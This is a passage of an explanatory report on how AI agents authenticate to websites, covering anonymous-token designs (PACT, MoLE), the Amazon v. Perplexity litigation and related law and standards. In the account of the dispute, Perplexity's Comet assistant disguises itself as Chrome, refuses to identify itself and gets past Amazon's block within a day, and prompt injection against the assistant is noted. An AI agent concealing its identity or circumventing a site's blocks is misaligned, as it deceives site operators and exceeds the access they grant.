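Apple has used a milder form of device attestation since 2022. Its Private Access Tokens give each device a limited batch of single-use tokens, which sites can accept without being able to link one visit to another. Mozilla credits Apple with showing that sites find such limits useful, but objects that only people with approved hardware can get the tokens. Apple's design protects privacy only if the party that checks the device and the party that issues the tokens do not collude. Apple can choose partners it trusts, but an open system where anyone may take either role cannot rely on such trust.

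### How an agent gets in under PACT

Mozilla observes that bots do most of their harm through volume. A site therefore only needs to know that a visitor is within a usage limit, provided that attackers can't easily get new identities and start again. Approved hardware is hard for attackers to get in bulk, but so are paid subscriptions, phone numbers and established accounts.

PACT has its own names for the parties and tokens:

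| Term | Meaning | In the case of the boots |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A party that vouches for people it already knows | The user's VPN company |
| Endorsement | A token from an Anchor | Stored in the user's browser |
| Moderator | The party that sets and enforces a site's limits | The shop, or a company that filters its traffic |
| Credential | A token from a Moderator with a hidden balance | Also stored in the browser |

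The agent would get into the shop as follows:

1. While the user is logged in to the VPN company's website, the company gives the browser a small batch of Endorsements.
2. The user later sends an agent to the shop. The Moderator asks for a Credential and specifies which Anchors it trusts.
3. If the browser has no Credential for this Moderator, it spends an Endorsement to get one. The Moderator learns that one of its trusted Anchors issued the Endorsement, but not which one.
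4. The browser presents the Credential. The Moderator checks whether the balance is high enough, adjusts it, and sends back a replacement.

The browser would do all this in the background. The Moderator knows how much it adds or subtracts each time, but it never sees the balance of the Credential in front of it. In this invented example, a new Credential starts at 50, each page costs 1, and the shop adds 40 after a purchase:

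| Event | Hidden balance | What the Moderator learns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent views 30 pages | 20 | The balance was high enough each time |
| The user buys the boots | 60 | The balance was high enough |
| The agent requests 60 more pages | 0 | The balance was high enough each time |
| The agent requests another page | 0 | The balance is too low |

A Moderator can also cut off a misbehaving visitor by not returning a replacement token. If the Moderator covers many sites, good behaviour at one site improves the visitor's access to the others, and bad behaviour reduces it.

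An agent can use its user's Credentials, as in this example, so the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. The shop cannot tell from the Credential whether it is dealing with the user or the agent. Alternatively, an operator can run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents, and each Moderator can decide whether to trust that Anchor.

Cloudflare's announcement describes the tokens as proof that "a human is in the loop", issued by sites with strong knowledge of "personhood". Claburn (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with big browsers*, points out that the partners had not made clear what personhood meant, especially as it seemed to include authorised software. Mozilla's design offers weaker proof, because a Credential shows only that an Anchor vouched for somebody and that the balance is high enough. The agent may be shopping without that person's supervision.

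### Why sites cannot link two visits

PACT builds on Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol that let users of the anonymous browser Tor solve fewer CAPTCHAs. PACT needs more complex cryptography, but an older method, the RSA blind signature, shows how an issuer can sign a token without seeing it.

The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. Its signature on a token *m* is *m*ᵈ mod *N*, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives *m* again. To hide the token, the browser picks a random number *r* and sends the issuer

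*b* = *m* × *r*ᵉ mod *N*

The issuer signs *b* and returns *m*ᵈ × *r* mod *N*. The browser divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen.

For example, let *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The browser chooses the token 5 and the random number *r* = 2. It sends the issuer 7, gets back 28, and divides by 2 to obtain the signature 14. A site that later receives 5 and 14 can verify the signature by checking that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28. Even if it compares records with the site, it cannot tell which token produced the 7, because some choice of *r* would fit any of the tokens it signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

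PACT also has to hide which site issued a visitor's token. If a site learned that a visitor had a token from a particular newspaper, it would know that the visitor had been there, and several such issuers together could identify one person. The browser therefore proves only that its Endorsement came from some member of the Moderator's trusted set. Each Credential is single-use, and the Moderator cannot recognise its replacement when it is later used. Each site may name only one Moderator, so that it cannot learn about visitors from which Credentials they hold.

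Other information can still help identify a visitor. Claburn notes that PACT does not address existing ways to fingerprint browsers, and a site still sees an IP address. If a browser takes unusually long to answer a request for a Credential, it has probably just exchanged an Endorsement for one, so the Moderator can link the two events. A Moderator that trusts only one Anchor also knows where every Endorsement came from.

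### From announcement to drafts

The design work began before the announcement. Schlesinger (2026), a Google engineer, reported on 8 May that participants in a workshop at Cloudflare's London office had made reducing obstacles for users their top priority and had included AI agents in browsers in the scope of the work. The group named its architecture Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE). By late May the IETF had a mailing list for it but no working group.

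On 6 July, three engineers, one each from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, published a detailed design as an IETF draft. The draft, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), defines the parties, the exchanges between them and the privacy goals. The goals include protection against anyone who records today's traffic and analyses it years later with a powerful quantum computer. A companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (IETF, 2026), specifies two kinds of Endorsement and three kinds of Credential. *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Jackson and Meunier, 2026) specifies how browsers would send them.

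These are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed, and the architecture draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The partners gave no date for deploying PACT, and *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) confirmed on 31 July that PACT was still not live. Web Bot Auth, by contrast, was in use within weeks of its first draft.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication

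The July 2026 draft by Rescorla and Barnes applies the MoLE design to bots. Under their Anonymous Bot Authentication, an operator registers with an Anchor that publishes its conditions. The operator might have to show that it is a registered company or holds a domain name, or pay $100. The Anchor then issues an Endorsement that the bot can use at any number of sites.

The bot shows a site that it has an Endorsement by means of a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But a bot that could get a fresh Credential whenever it liked would escape every limit. The proof therefore includes a value called a nullifier, which works roughly like this:

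nullifier = *f*(secret in the Endorsement, shop.example, time window)

If the same bot asks shop.example for a second Credential within the window, the nullifier is the same, so the shop can refuse. The nullifier is different at another shop, so the two shops cannot match their records. Rescorla and Barnes note that MoLE's version appears to leave out the site's name, which could prevent a bot from using one Endorsement at several sites.

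A site that receives a signed request under Web Bot Auth learns the operator's web address. Anonymous Bot Authentication hides it:

| Can the site... | Signed request | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the operator's domain? | Yes | No, only the Anchor, and the design can hide that too |
| Recognise the same bot on its next visit? | Yes | No |
| Limit each bot's requests? | Yes | Yes, without knowing which bot it is |
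| Admit or block one named operator? | Yes | No |
| Admit only bots that meet a condition, such as payment? | Yes, if it knows who meets it | Yes, through the Anchor's rules |
| Check one operator's behaviour over time? | Yes | No |

Rescorla and Barnes deliberately left out blocking by name to make it harder for sites to discriminate against particular bots. Consumer Reports' price-checking bot would benefit, because a shop could not single it out by name. The shop might still show all bots different prices from those it shows people, or recognise this bot by its IP address.

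New operators, who have no reputation yet, would also benefit. A site cannot set different limits for two bots with the same Anchor, so it treats a newcomer the same as the Anchor's established members. But if another member misbehaves and sites stop trusting the Anchor, the newcomer shares the consequences.

### Whose tokens would count

rud.is grants that vouching for a person differs from vouching for a device, but argues that PACT would distribute power in much the same way as Web Environment Integrity. A small group would decide who is legitimate, and the people it refused would have no standing to object. The blog also doubts the partners' motives. Google earns money from users it can identify, Microsoft sells identity services, and Cloudflare both hosts agents and filters visitors.

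The designers reply that any website can become an Anchor, that each site chooses its Moderator, and that each Moderator chooses its Anchors. A new Anchor would not need a dominant company's permission to start. This answers the objection about who may issue tokens, but an Anchor is useful only if Moderators accept its tokens. Several features of the design could lead Moderators to accept tokens from only a few Anchors.

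One is the starting balance, which has to give every visitor the same initial access because a Moderator cannot see which Anchor vouched for them. Mozilla says that in practice the weakest Anchor determines how much access that is. A Moderator that wants to give more therefore has a reason to drop its weaker Anchors. Schlesinger and colleagues expect less reliable Anchors to remain usable, because a Moderator can adjust each balance once it sees how the visitor behaves.

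Moderators would also have trouble judging new Anchors, because if abuse increased, they could not see whose Endorsements the abusers had used. Mozilla warns that sites might then trust only a few safe choices and create "a new form of gatekeeper". It proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which several parties could combine into an abuse score for each Anchor without learning about individual visitors. Mozilla calls solving this problem essential for openness, but the architecture draft's section on it contains only a note to discuss possible methods.

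Browser makers would also have some power over Anchors. The draft lets them treat an Anchor's Endorsements as unusable until enough people hold them, because a very small group gives its members little anonymity. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla could therefore decide how many holders an Anchor needs before its Endorsements can be used.

Large Moderators also have an advantage. If 100 shops each let a visitor read 50 pages, a scraper with a reusable Endorsement can read 5,000 pages in total, but only 200 if the shops share a Moderator and a single limit of 200. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that Moderators benefit from scale, and list this as a remaining centralisation risk. Cloudflare would be an obvious candidate for a large Moderator because it already filters traffic for many sites.

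Tokens could also become practically necessary without anyone deciding to require them. At first, according to rud.is, a token only spares its holder a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, each site becomes a little more suspicious of visitors without one, until those visitors can hardly get in. Archive crawlers, security researchers, news readers and people with unusual browsers might all lose access. Gmail and Yahoo announced a date for their email rules, so senders knew what was changing and who was responsible, but with PACT there might be no announcement to object to.

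Mozilla answers that visitors without tokens could still solve a CAPTCHA, create an account or log in, as they do today. But Mozilla also says that CAPTCHAs no longer stop bots, so sites may well abandon them once most visitors have tokens. That would leave visitors without tokens only accounts and logins, the identity checks PACT is supposed to replace.

### Token farming

If tokens open doors, people will sell them. An abuser can create accounts in bulk, collect an Endorsement for each, and spend them elsewhere. Schlesinger and colleagues give a simple formula for the damage. If a Credential allows *X* requests before the Moderator cuts it off, and the abuser has *E* Endorsements, then

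total requests = *X* × *E*

Suppose a scraper wants a million pages and can read 500 with each Credential, so it needs 2,000 Endorsements. The scraper pays $10,000 if each Endorsement requires a $5 subscription, but only $100 if an Anchor endorses free accounts that cost 5 cents each to create. These prices are invented, but they show why the system depends on how careful Anchors are. Rescorla and Barnes give a similar warning about cheap registration, and add that two bots can pool their allowances if they want pages from different sites.

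rud.is predicts that farming would push PACT back towards device checks. An Anchor that limits how many tokens each person gets has to count them against something stable, and a device is the obvious choice. Apple's tokens already depend on one.

The designers' best reply is that an Anchor can count against the subscription or phone number it already has on file. That works for a VPN company, but less well for a free service whose accounts cost almost nothing to create. The architecture also lets each Anchor set its own criteria, which could include device checks. If Anchors that check devices have the lowest abuse scores, Moderators may accept few others. This would happen more slowly than under Web Environment Integrity, and a site could still choose a more open Moderator, but people without approved devices could end up in much the same position.

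### What a site can trace afterwards

Anonymity causes a site the most trouble when the site discovers harm late. If the shop notices an agent overloading its server, it can reduce the agent's balance or withhold the next Credential. If it finds out a week later that someone copied its whole catalogue, it has no Credential to cancel and cannot tell which visits came from the same visitor. With signed requests, it could find the operator's domain in its logs, block that domain and try to contact the owner.

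The Anchor may know the user's name and payment details, but it cannot identify which of its users visited the shop. This holds even if the Anchor and the Moderator want to cooperate, because the system creates no record that links the user to the visit. Rescorla and Barnes accept that this makes it harder to detect patterns of misuse such as credential stuffing, in which a bot tries stolen passwords on many accounts.

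How much an agent's anonymity matters depends on what the agent is doing. When it orders boots, the shop gets a payment and a delivery address it can trace, even if the agent browsed anonymously. When it only reads product pages, a limit on requests may be all the shop needs, and a name would mostly help the shop track customers or exclude rivals and critics. The difficult cases are in between, such as an agent that posts false reviews through a new account. The anonymous token reveals nothing about who sent it, and the account may contain only an invented name.

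The missing records can also hurt an innocent user. Suppose a Moderator that covers thousands of sites mistakes a user's agent for an abusive bot and withholds its next Credential. The user may be able to start again with another Endorsement. But if they complain, the Moderator cannot look up what went wrong, because it has no history it can connect to them.

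## Courts, legislation and public standards agencies on agent identity

Perplexity's shopping agent could enter Amazon's store without a signature or an anonymous token because it worked through its users' own Amazon accounts. Amazon asked the agent to identify itself, tried to block it, and sued in November 2025. With this case, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, became the first federal appeals court to consider how computer-crime law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Legislators have mostly required AI systems to identify themselves to people, which doesn't cover an agent connecting to a website's server.

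### What Amazon asked of agents

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), in the version of 30 May, include a section of "Agent Terms". They define an agent as any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action for someone, and they impose these conditions:

- The agent must put `Agent/[agent name]` in the User-Agent line of every request.
- It must not hide what it is, for example by imitating the speed of human typing or solving CAPTCHAs.
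- It must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a person or a computer.
- It must not get around any measure that blocks or limits agents.
- It must stay out if Amazon asks it to.

The first condition requires a declaration but not authentication, because Amazon does not ask for a signature. An agent that meets every condition still has no right to enter, since Amazon may limit agents "at our sole discretion".

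Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that Amazon's terms limited agents to the public parts of the site. The May 2025 text of the terms contains no such rule, though it would let Amazon impose one.

### How the dispute began

Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed itself, which made returns difficult (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

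In July 2025 Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on a user's instructions. Comet sent the same User-Agent line as Google's Chrome, so Amazon could not tell the assistant from a person. Amazon noticed the assistant in August and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the assistant. Kaba writes that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a new version that got past the block.

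The letter, dated 31 October, gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on 3 November to comply. Amazon sued the next day. It complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and didn't offer to add goods to an existing delivery. It also cited research showing that attackers could hijack the assistant with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the AI model in a web page.

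### Perplexity's answer

Perplexity argued on appeal that sending an agent to Amazon is no different from opening a browser and visiting the site, as PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reported. On this view, the agent has the same rights as its user, and Amazon has no reason to ask whether a customer is using one. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon could lose advertising revenue, which reached $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, because an agent can skip sponsored products.

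*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, makes the fullest technical case for the user's side. Rescorla is one of the two engineers who proposed Anonymous Bot Authentication. The post notes that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave also use Chrome's User-Agent line much of the time, because many sites work badly with browsers they don't recognise. It also warns that Amazon's argument would reach well beyond agents. Under that argument, a site could forbid ad blockers in its terms and then sue any browser maker that included one without announcing it.

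Compatibility explains why Comet resembled Chrome, but it explains less well why Perplexity would not add an agent label when Amazon asked for one. Amazon said in its complaint that other browsers with AI agents used distinct identifiers. The better explanation is that the label would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome, so Perplexity had nothing to gain by identifying them, whatever it thought of transparency.

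### How a letter can make access illegal

Amazon did not base its case on breach of contract. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do,
3. obtained information from a protected computer, and
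4. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Platforms can use anti-hacking law to enforce their own conditions on access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had accessed Facebook with users' consent and continued after Facebook blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. Under that rule, a platform can set its own conditions, send a letter to a company that ignores them, and have a claim under an anti-hacking statute if the company continues. The statute also carries criminal penalties, which ordinary breaches of contract do not.

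On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco applied this reasoning to Comet. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) quotes the finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The cost of the time Amazon's employees spent on tools to detect and block Comet easily exceeded the $5,000 threshold.

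Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the whole case. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy the customer data it had obtained there. Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond from Amazon to cover Perplexity's losses, but Chesney did not require one.

In August 2025, Perplexity could get around Amazon's block by releasing a new version of Comet, and Amazon could only respond with another block. The injunction would have made such a release contempt of court, for which a judge can impose fines until the company complies.

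Chesney's injunction kept Comet's agents out of customer accounts whether or not they identified themselves. It enforced Amazon's refusal to allow access rather than its identification rule, and did not order Comet to use Amazon's label. Amazon could then have let Perplexity back in on any terms it liked. The injunction bound only Perplexity and those acting with it, but other agent makers could expect the same result if they ignored a similar letter.

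### The appeal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues and asks for an injunction |
| 9 March 2026 | Chesney grants it, but delays it for a week |
| By 17 March | The Ninth Circuit pauses the order during the appeal |
| 11 June | The Ninth Circuit hears argument |
| 4 August | Three judges set the injunction aside |
| 18 August | Amazon asks the full court to rehear the case |
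| 10 September | The court refuses |
| By 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint |

The injunction therefore never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the pause on the day the order was due to start.

Outside groups supported each side. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, argued that news organisations depend on controlling access to their content and that an agent breaks the law when it enters a site that prohibits it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in a brief that Mozilla joined. At the hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to a new technology, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

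The August decision turned on the first element, access, rather than on authorisation. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out how the judges understood the assistant to work:

1. The user tells the assistant what to buy.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
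4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and they read "whoever" in the statute, which punishes "whoever" does so, as referring to a person. They considered the assistant a tool, so they held that the user had entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems to send messages through Facebook, and that case had mostly concerned authorisation.

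The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access were a crime, its users might be guilty of helping to commit it, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the state law defines access more broadly.

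Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), a case summary, reports that they considered a worse shopping experience an abstract injury and expected users to blame their chosen assistant for it. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon petitioned for a rehearing by the full court (FindLaw, 2026), but the appeals court refused (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then went back to the district court.

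### Where the agent runs

Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop without the connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller AI model on the user's computer so that the agent would work without that connection. Amazon would presumably object to that agent just as much.

But the same post gives a reason to doubt the court's distinction. A company could use the browser on a person's computer to send requests that the person never asked for. The traffic would come from the user's machine, yet most engineers would say that the company was visiting the site. The origin of a request is therefore an imperfect guide to who controls it. The judges indicated that the result might be different if an agent had more autonomy or a company controlled its agent more closely.

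Many agents run entirely on their operator's computers. Meta's Muse, for example, shops from cloud servers, so its requests go straight from Meta's systems to the shop. Cooley advises developers that agents of this kind carry more legal risk. An agent that runs in the cloud and signs every request could therefore carry more risk under the CFAA than one that runs on a laptop and falsely identifies itself as Chrome. No court has ruled on a signed agent, but the August decision does not treat operators more favorably for identifying themselves.

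Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon has since blocked Muse from its store. In its amended complaint against Perplexity, Amazon alleges that Perplexity made a claim to the Ninth Circuit that conflicted with what its own servers did. The August decision depended heavily on their behavior, so a factual dispute about it could reopen the question of access.

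### What the rulings leave undecided

The judges were assessing Amazon's chances on an early record, and they limited the decision to access under the two statutes, so several claims remain possible. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

| Claim | Against | Position after August 2026 |
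|---|---|---|
| Computer access | Perplexity | Unlikely to succeed on the facts then before the court |
| Computer access | The user | Undecided, though the judges were reluctant to see users prosecuted |
| Breach of Amazon's terms | The user | Open |
| Breach of contract, or a tort such as interference with property | Perplexity | Open |

In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". The Agent Terms apply to anyone who uses an agent in the store, and Amazon can close the accounts of people who break them. Amazon could therefore enforce its identification rule against shoppers, which is odd because they have the least control over whether an agent complies. A Comet user cannot easily change what the assistant puts in its User-Agent line and may not know that the line exists.

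Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, sees problems however courts rule. If sites can create legal barriers simply by writing them into their terms, people will have to check the terms of every service they visit or risk a lawsuit. Otherwise, the law does not support a site's clearly stated wish to keep agents out, and sites need some such power against hostile traffic. Goldman also recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce seats. Under the reasoning of the August decision, Ticketmaster might have had to sue the brokers instead.

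The decision did not give agents a right of access. Amazon may still block Comet by technical means, and, at least under the CFAA, Perplexity may still try to get around the block. Amazon has a firmer basis for the rules it sets for sellers. In March 2026 it added an Agent Policy to its seller agreement, requiring automated software to identify itself. Sellers who depend on Amazon for income have a strong reason to comply, whatever the courts decide about browsers.

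### Laws about telling people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act superficially resembles the identification rule that Amazon wanted. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

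A natural person is a human being. When the boots agent requests a product page, the shop's server responds, and no human being is misled. The disclosure duty would probably apply if the agent opened a chat with the shop's staff to ask whether the boots run small. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. A review written by an agent might need such a mark, but the rule wasn't written for page requests or orders for boots.

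California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, comes closer in one respect, because its definition of a "person" includes companies, so a bot could in principle break it by deceiving a shop. But the law prohibits only using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication, and only to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Comet's Chrome label concealed the assistant, but the orders the assistant placed were real. The law also defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated. A customer's own Amazon account that an assistant uses now and then would not meet that definition.

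China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. Like the European marking rule, they apply to content and do not require software to identify itself when it requests a page. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access to computers and has no special rule for AI agents, so a British court could face the same question about whose permission counts.

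| Law | Who or what it protects | Must the boots agent identify itself to the shop's server? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact with AI or see its output | No |
| California's bot law | People and companies deceived in a sale or an election | Not for an ordinary purchase |
| China's labelling rules | People who see AI-generated content | No |
| US BOTS Act of 2016 | Ticket sellers and buyers | No |

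The BOTS Act helps websites in a different way, by making it illegal to get around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their purchase limits. Sellers choose the limits and controls, but the FTC and state attorneys general decide when to sue. The Act does not require ticket-buying software to identify itself, and it covers only one market with a well-known abuse. A general law of this kind would give Amazon much of what it sought from Chesney, including the power to exclude a competitor's agent, unless legislators restricted the purposes for which a site could use the law.

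None of these laws creates a register of agents or specifies a credential, so an operator could comply with all of them and still send requests that a shop cannot trace to anyone.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST has taken up the technical question that those laws do not address. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify their agents, control what the agents may do, and keep records that link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The centre invited comments until 2 April.

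NIST suggested building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. A user could in principle allow an agent buying boots to place the order but not to change the delivery address. Comet had no such limits at Amazon, because it worked inside the user's logged-in session and Amazon had not agreed to offer it narrower access. OAuth needs the site's cooperation, so it could not have settled a dispute over whether the site should allow the agent.

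The concept paper focused on agents that organisations use in their own systems. An organisation can decide which agents to install and issue credentials to each. A shop on the open web has no such control over its visitors, which is the problem Web Bot Auth tries to address.

Later that month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols, and research agent security and identity. In January, the centre had asked the public for information about securing agents.

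NIST is not a regulator, and private companies may ignore its guidance. Its recommendations on email had little effect on federal agencies until the Department of Homeland Security made similar measures compulsory a year later. Its work on agents could become binding in the same way, through an order to federal agencies or a condition in government contracts. Unless that happens, NIST's influence depends on whether companies find its guidance useful, much as the IETF's does.

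### When the EU overruled the browser makers

European legislators have already overridden a private register once, in a dispute about identifying websites to people. A browser opens a secure connection only if the site presents a certificate from an issuer the browser trusts. The makers of the main browsers and operating systems keep the registers of trusted issuers and set the conditions for inclusion. An issuer they remove loses most of its business because visitors to its customers' sites see a security warning.

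The EU had its own system of "qualified" website certificates, which state the legal identity of a site's owner. National authorities supervise the companies that issue them. Browser makers did not have to accept these issuers or show the owner's name, and they had largely stopped displaying such names prominently because few users noticed them. In 2021, the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognize the certificates, in Article 45 of a revised eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification.

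Security researchers objected that the proposed EU rule would take away browser makers' power to remove a dangerous issuer. Browser makers had used that power in 2011 against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates under government supervision. An intruder had used DigiNotar's systems to create false certificates, including one for Google that somebody then used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting the company within days. The researchers feared that under the proposed rule, a browser might have to keep accepting such a company until a government acted. A government that controlled an issuer could also have it produce false certificates and use them to spy on people anywhere in the EU. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter against the text in November 2023.

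The final regulation, which came into force in May 2024, kept the requirement that browsers recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way, though small browser companies are exempt for their first five years. One of the negotiators' two concessions on security is in the introductory recitals, which preserve browser makers' freedom to protect encrypted connections with the technology they consider most appropriate. On that reading, a browser can keep its own list of issuers for encryption and use the EU certificate only to show who owns the site. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create rules, so this protection is weaker than the critics wanted.

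The other concession, in the binding text, allows a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach to take precautionary measures against the certificates involved. The browser maker must notify the Commission and the national supervisor in writing, giving its reasons and describing the measures. The supervisor then investigates and, if it decides that the issuer may keep its qualified status, asks the browser maker to lift the measures.

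Under these rules, an issuer that a browser shuts out gets written reasons and an investigation by a public authority. An operator that Cloudflare removes from its list of verified bots has no comparable body to turn to. Public oversight sacrifices some speed and security, because a supervisor can be slow or mistaken, and a browser maker may have to restore certificates it still considers unsafe.

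## What the cases share, where email misleads, and who can be held to account

Six attempts to make senders, callers or agents identify themselves have now run long enough to compare.

| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who enforced it | Penalty | Result | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's reject policy, 2014 | The DMARC consortium wrote the method, and Yahoo chose the policy | Yahoo and other mail providers | Refused mail | Forgeries almost stopped, and mailing lists broke | None |
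| Bulk-mail rules, 2024–25 | Standards groups wrote the methods, and Google, Yahoo and Microsoft the terms | The three companies | Delayed, junked or refused mail | DMARC on about twice the share of popular domains, more than half of them without full enforcement | The company that refused the mail |
| US federal email, 2017 | DHS, using existing standards | DHS | Scans and monthly reports, but no fines | At least 74% of domains at p=reject within a year | DHS |
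| Signed telephone calls, from 2021 | Engineers wrote the method, and Congress and the FCC made it compulsory | The FCC, an industry board and other carriers | Loss of the right to sign calls or pass them on | About 55% of calls signed on arrival, including many illegal ones | The FCC and the courts |
| Cloudflare's register | Cloudflare | Cloudflare and the sites that use it | Blocking by default | Several large AI companies sign some of their requests | Cloudflare |
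| Amazon's Agent Terms, 2025 | Amazon | Amazon, which also asked a court for help | Blocking and a lawsuit | Perplexity refused to label its assistant | The courts |

Publishing a standard seldom led most people to use it. SPF comes closest to an exception, but it took two decades to reach 60% of popular domains. Adoption usually sped up once somebody could refuse service to non-adopters or order them to comply, although for most Dutch ministries the prospect of having to explain non-adoption publicly seems to have been enough.

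Most organizations then did just enough to avoid the penalty. Bulk senders published p=none because Google required only that, while US agencies published p=reject because DHS required it. Many telephone carriers signed calls without finding out who was calling. PayPal, which was losing money to forgeries, went further than anyone required.

Whether the enforcer was a company or a government mattered less than one might expect. DHS got stricter policies from its agencies than Google got from bulk senders. The FCC's call-signing rule, backed by an act of Congress, has reached only about half of calls, and Amazon could not get one browser to add a label. DHS and Google had an advantage because they could see who had not complied. DHS could look up any agency's DNS record, and Gmail's servers check every incoming message. When a call arrives unsigned, by contrast, the carrier may have failed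 to sign it or an old circuit may have dropped the signature. Amazon could not tell Comet from Chrome by the name Comet sent.

The options for appeal depend on who enforces the rule. A carrier can challenge the FCC in court, but most people whom a company shuts out can complain only to that company. A company that can shut others out by itself rarely has to defend its rule to a judge. Judges heard Perplexity's objections to Amazon's rule only because Amazon's own block had failed and Amazon needed a court order.

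### What a missing signature tells a website

The email comparison is weakest on whether an enforcer can tell who has not complied. Mail travels between servers, and anyone who runs a mail server can set up SPF and DKIM, so Gmail could refuse every unauthenticated message and still leave every honest sender a way to comply. Many visitors to a website, however, are people using ordinary browsers, which don't sign requests. A shop that refused all unsigned requests would block these customers as well as bots.

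*Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a service can demand an identifier from every caller only if all its callers are agents. For services that people also use, the paper suggests CAPTCHA-like tests as a stopgap to pick out the callers that have to identify themselves, though the requirement then depends on how well the tests tell agents from people.

We can express an agent operator's choice in a simple formula. Suppose that a visit is worth *v* to the operator and that signing costs *c* per visit. Sites refuse a share *b* of signed visits. They also detect and refuse a share *d* of the agent's unsigned visits. Signing pays when

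*v*(1 − *b*) − *c* > *v*(1 − *d*), which is the same as *v*(*d* − *b*) > *c*

These invented figures show how much depends on the site:

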